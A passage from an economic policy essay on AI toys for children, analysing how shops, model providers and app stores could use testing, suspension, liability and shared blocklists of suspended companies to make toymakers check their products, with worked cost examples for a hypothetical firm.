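The cost of testing probably does not explain why Amazon waited. Two US senators wrote that searching Amazon for "AI toys" returned more than 2,000 results (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Even if each result were a different toy, ten half-hour conversations with each would take about 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five or six full-time employees. Amazon could easily afford this, although it would have to repeat the tests as the toys changed.

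Amazon removed toys from careful companies as well as careless ones. The eight brands included GoLabs and Alilo, whose toys gave explicit answers in PIRG's 2026 tests, but also Miko and Curio. Miko says PIRG's report found that its platform had the most consistent safety guardrails, and Curio's rocket also kept to its limits. A shop that removes toys regardless of test results gives toymakers no incentive to test them. Amazon can restore that incentive by making approval depend on good test results, which eBay can't do while it bans the toys completely.

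Toymakers may also try to avoid these rules by changing how they describe their products. Fairplay said that after the removals, Amazon still sold AI companions marketed to adults and had missed a few children's toys. The maker of Kumma gave no age range for the bear, so a shop that relied on the seller's label might not have treated it as a children's product.

### Suspending a company

A provider can cut off a company within a day, as OpenAI did after PIRG's report on Kumma. This affects toys that customers already own, which stop talking unless their maker connects them to another model. A shop can only prevent new sales. The groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay also asked them to warn earlier buyers and offer refunds, but Brinsa notes that neither company mentioned this in its public statement. The drawback of a provider's suspension is that owners who were happy with a product lose it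 without warning.

The threat of suspension can make a company careful in advance if the company has enough to lose. The version of the invented company that pays $4 per subscriber in API fees expects future profits worth $3.4 million. If an accident would cost it only its assets and one month's profit, testing costs about $50,000 a year more than it saves. But if the provider inspected randomly chosen products and permanently cut off any company that hadn't tested, a yearly inspection chance of about 1.5% would be enough to make this company test. At $5,000 per inspection, the provider would spend an average of only $75 a year per account.

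This depends on the suspension being permanent. If opening a new account or switching providers cost the company $50,000, the provider would have to inspect it almost every year to have the same effect. PIRG's sign-up test suggests that starting again would often cost far less.

The version of the company with $15 fees can't afford to test, no matter what the provider threatens, so it would sell the untested product until it was caught. Inspections could still protect people by removing such a company from the market, but they would make it test only if its rivals faced the same inspections, allowing it to raise its price.

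### Why providers check so little

Suppose an accident would damage the provider's reputation and cost it $500,000 in profit. If the company with $15 fees tested its product, the chance of an accident would fall by four percentage points, saving the provider an average of $20,000 a year. But the company pays the provider $900,000 a year in fees. If a fifth of that is profit, the provider risks losing $180,000 a year by insisting on tests that the company can't afford.

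The provider could instead pay for the testing by cutting the company's fees by $52,000. Checking the results would cost another $5,000, bringing the total to almost three times what the provider would save. The provider therefore does best to serve the company without asking about tests.

Testing would reduce the expected harm to victims by $200,000 a year, ten times what it would save the provider. But neither the provider nor the company has a financial reason to count harm it doesn't pay for. Testing would save the two of them a combined $28,000, less than half its cost.

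Even a short sign-up form could cost a provider money. If extra questions led 2% of low-cost companies that build on AI models to choose a rival, the provider would lose an average of $3,600 a year in profit per applicant. The questions would have to lower the yearly chance of an accident by about 0.7 percentage points to be worth asking. A provider has more reason to worry about losing applicants if its rivals ask nothing.

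After a scandal, the harm to the provider's reputation grows for as long as it keeps serving the company, and a small account brings in little profit. Providers will therefore probably act fast against companies in the news but make little effort to find others like them. They will probably also be slower to suspend large customers, since a company ten times the size of the hypothetical one would bring the provider $1.8 million in yearly profit.

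### What liability would change for gatekeepers

Under residual liability, the provider would treat victims' losses as its own, up to the part of the $4.8 million shortfall that it had to pay. The table shows the provider's expected yearly profit from the hypothetical company.

| What the provider does | No liability | Liable for a quarter of the shortfall | Liable for the whole shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
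| Serves the company untested | $155,000 | $95,000 | −$85,000 |
| Pays for testing through lower fees, and checks it | $118,000 | $106,000 | $70,000 |
| Refuses to serve the company | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The provider prefers testing once it is liable for just under a fifth of the shortfall. A law could therefore change the provider's behaviour without making it pay for the whole shortfall, although victims would still bear most of the loss under partial liability.

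The economists Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier study this question more generally in *Holding Platforms Liable*. They find that platform liability is unnecessary if the firms using the platform can pay for the harm they do, as with the manufacturers in Hay and Spier's model. If the firms cannot pay, liability gives the platform a reason to raise its price to keep dangerous firms away and to spend more on finding and removing them. The best level of liability may be less than full, and depends partly on whether the victims are customers or bystanders.

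Platform liability can also affect careful companies. *Platform Liability and Innovation*, by Doh-Shin Jeon, Yassine Lefouili and Leonardo Madio, examines platforms that host products which infringe intellectual property. Removing those products leaves innovators with less competition, which encourages innovation. But liability can change how many buyers and sellers use the platform, and this can reverse the effect. Similarly, careful toymakers might gain if gatekeepers removed rivals that undercut them by skipping tests, but lose if higher fees drove many parents away from AI toys.

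A model provider, an app store and a shop could each have stopped the same talking bear, so a law would also have to specify how they share the liability. Otherwise each might rely on the others to check the bear, as providers and integrators can do with safety work.

### Where banned companies go

A company that loses access to one provider can rent from another or download an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone run a copy. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model in early December. A delay that short would do little to discourage a toymaker. Once the company runs its own copy, no provider can read its traffic or suspend its access.

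Bans can therefore increase harm. Suppose 100 companies like the invented one skip testing, and together they cause $25 million a year in expected harm. A provider bans them all. Those that switch to downloaded models lose the provider's filters, and their yearly chance of an accident rises from 5% to 8%. If half of them switch and the rest close, the expected harm falls only to $20 million. If 63 or more switch, it is higher than before the ban. The provider might reduce harm more by keeping such companies as customers and blocking more of the model's replies.

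Not every banned company will switch so easily, however. A ten-person toymaker may not know how to run a model itself, and would then need a hosting company, which can also refuse it. Shops and app stores can still reject a product after its maker changes model providers, but their checks don't cover companies that sell through their own websites, as FoloToy does.

### Harmless companies and competitors

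Strict checks on all integrators would be wasteful, because most make nothing as risky as a companion for small children. If a provider had 100,000 small accounts, inspecting them all at $5,000 each would cost $500 million. If 500 of them made children's toys or companion apps, inspecting only those would cost $2.5 million. The developer of a program that sorts email would only have to answer one extra question at sign-up. The provider could check for false answers by searching system prompts for signs of a children's product.

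A model provider or app store may also use safety as an excuse to exclude a competitor. OpenAI has a partnership with Mattel, so it has a commercial interest in which toymakers succeed. There is no sign that this interest influenced its decision to suspend FoloToy, and PIRG's findings were enough to justify the suspension. But an integrator that fails a secret test can't tell whether the provider treated it fairly. A provider could make its decisions easier to trust by publishing its criteria, applying them to its own and its partners' products, and letting an outside body hear appeals.

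Competition law gives developers limited protection against being refused access. In the United States, a company acting alone can usually choose its customers. The European Union restricts dominant companies more, and its Digital Markets Act requires the largest app stores to give developers access on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Neither approach prevents a model provider or app store from refusing unsafe products if it applies the same standard to everyone.

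### Shared lists of suspended companies

Providers could make suspensions harder to evade by telling one another which companies they have cut off. Their shared list would need to identify each registered business and the people who run it, because a company can open a new account under another name. It would therefore hold personal data and need rules on who may see it and how long entries last.

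A shared list of suspended customers would also make mistakes more harmful. Suppose each provider wrongly suspends 1% of its careful customers in a year. A company that rents models from three providers has about a 3% chance of at least one wrongful suspension. Without a shared list, it would normally lose one model and could move its product to the other two. If all three providers automatically followed the list, it would lose every model at once and might have to close before anyone heard its appeal.

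Automatic exclusion of listed companies is also the approach most likely to break competition law. If competing providers agree not to serve a listed company, they are engaging in a joint boycott, which regulators treat with much more suspicion than one provider's independent refusal. A safety purpose would not necessarily protect the agreement, particularly if the listed company competed with one of the providers.

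A list would be easier to defend if it contained only facts, such as the rule a company had broken and the evidence, and left each provider to decide for itself. An independent body could keep the list and answer queries about individual applicants, so that providers did not learn who their rivals' customers were or how much they bought. Each provider could also publish its own suspensions. That would require no agreement with competitors and would let shops and parents see the information, but a company could sue a provider that falsely accused it.
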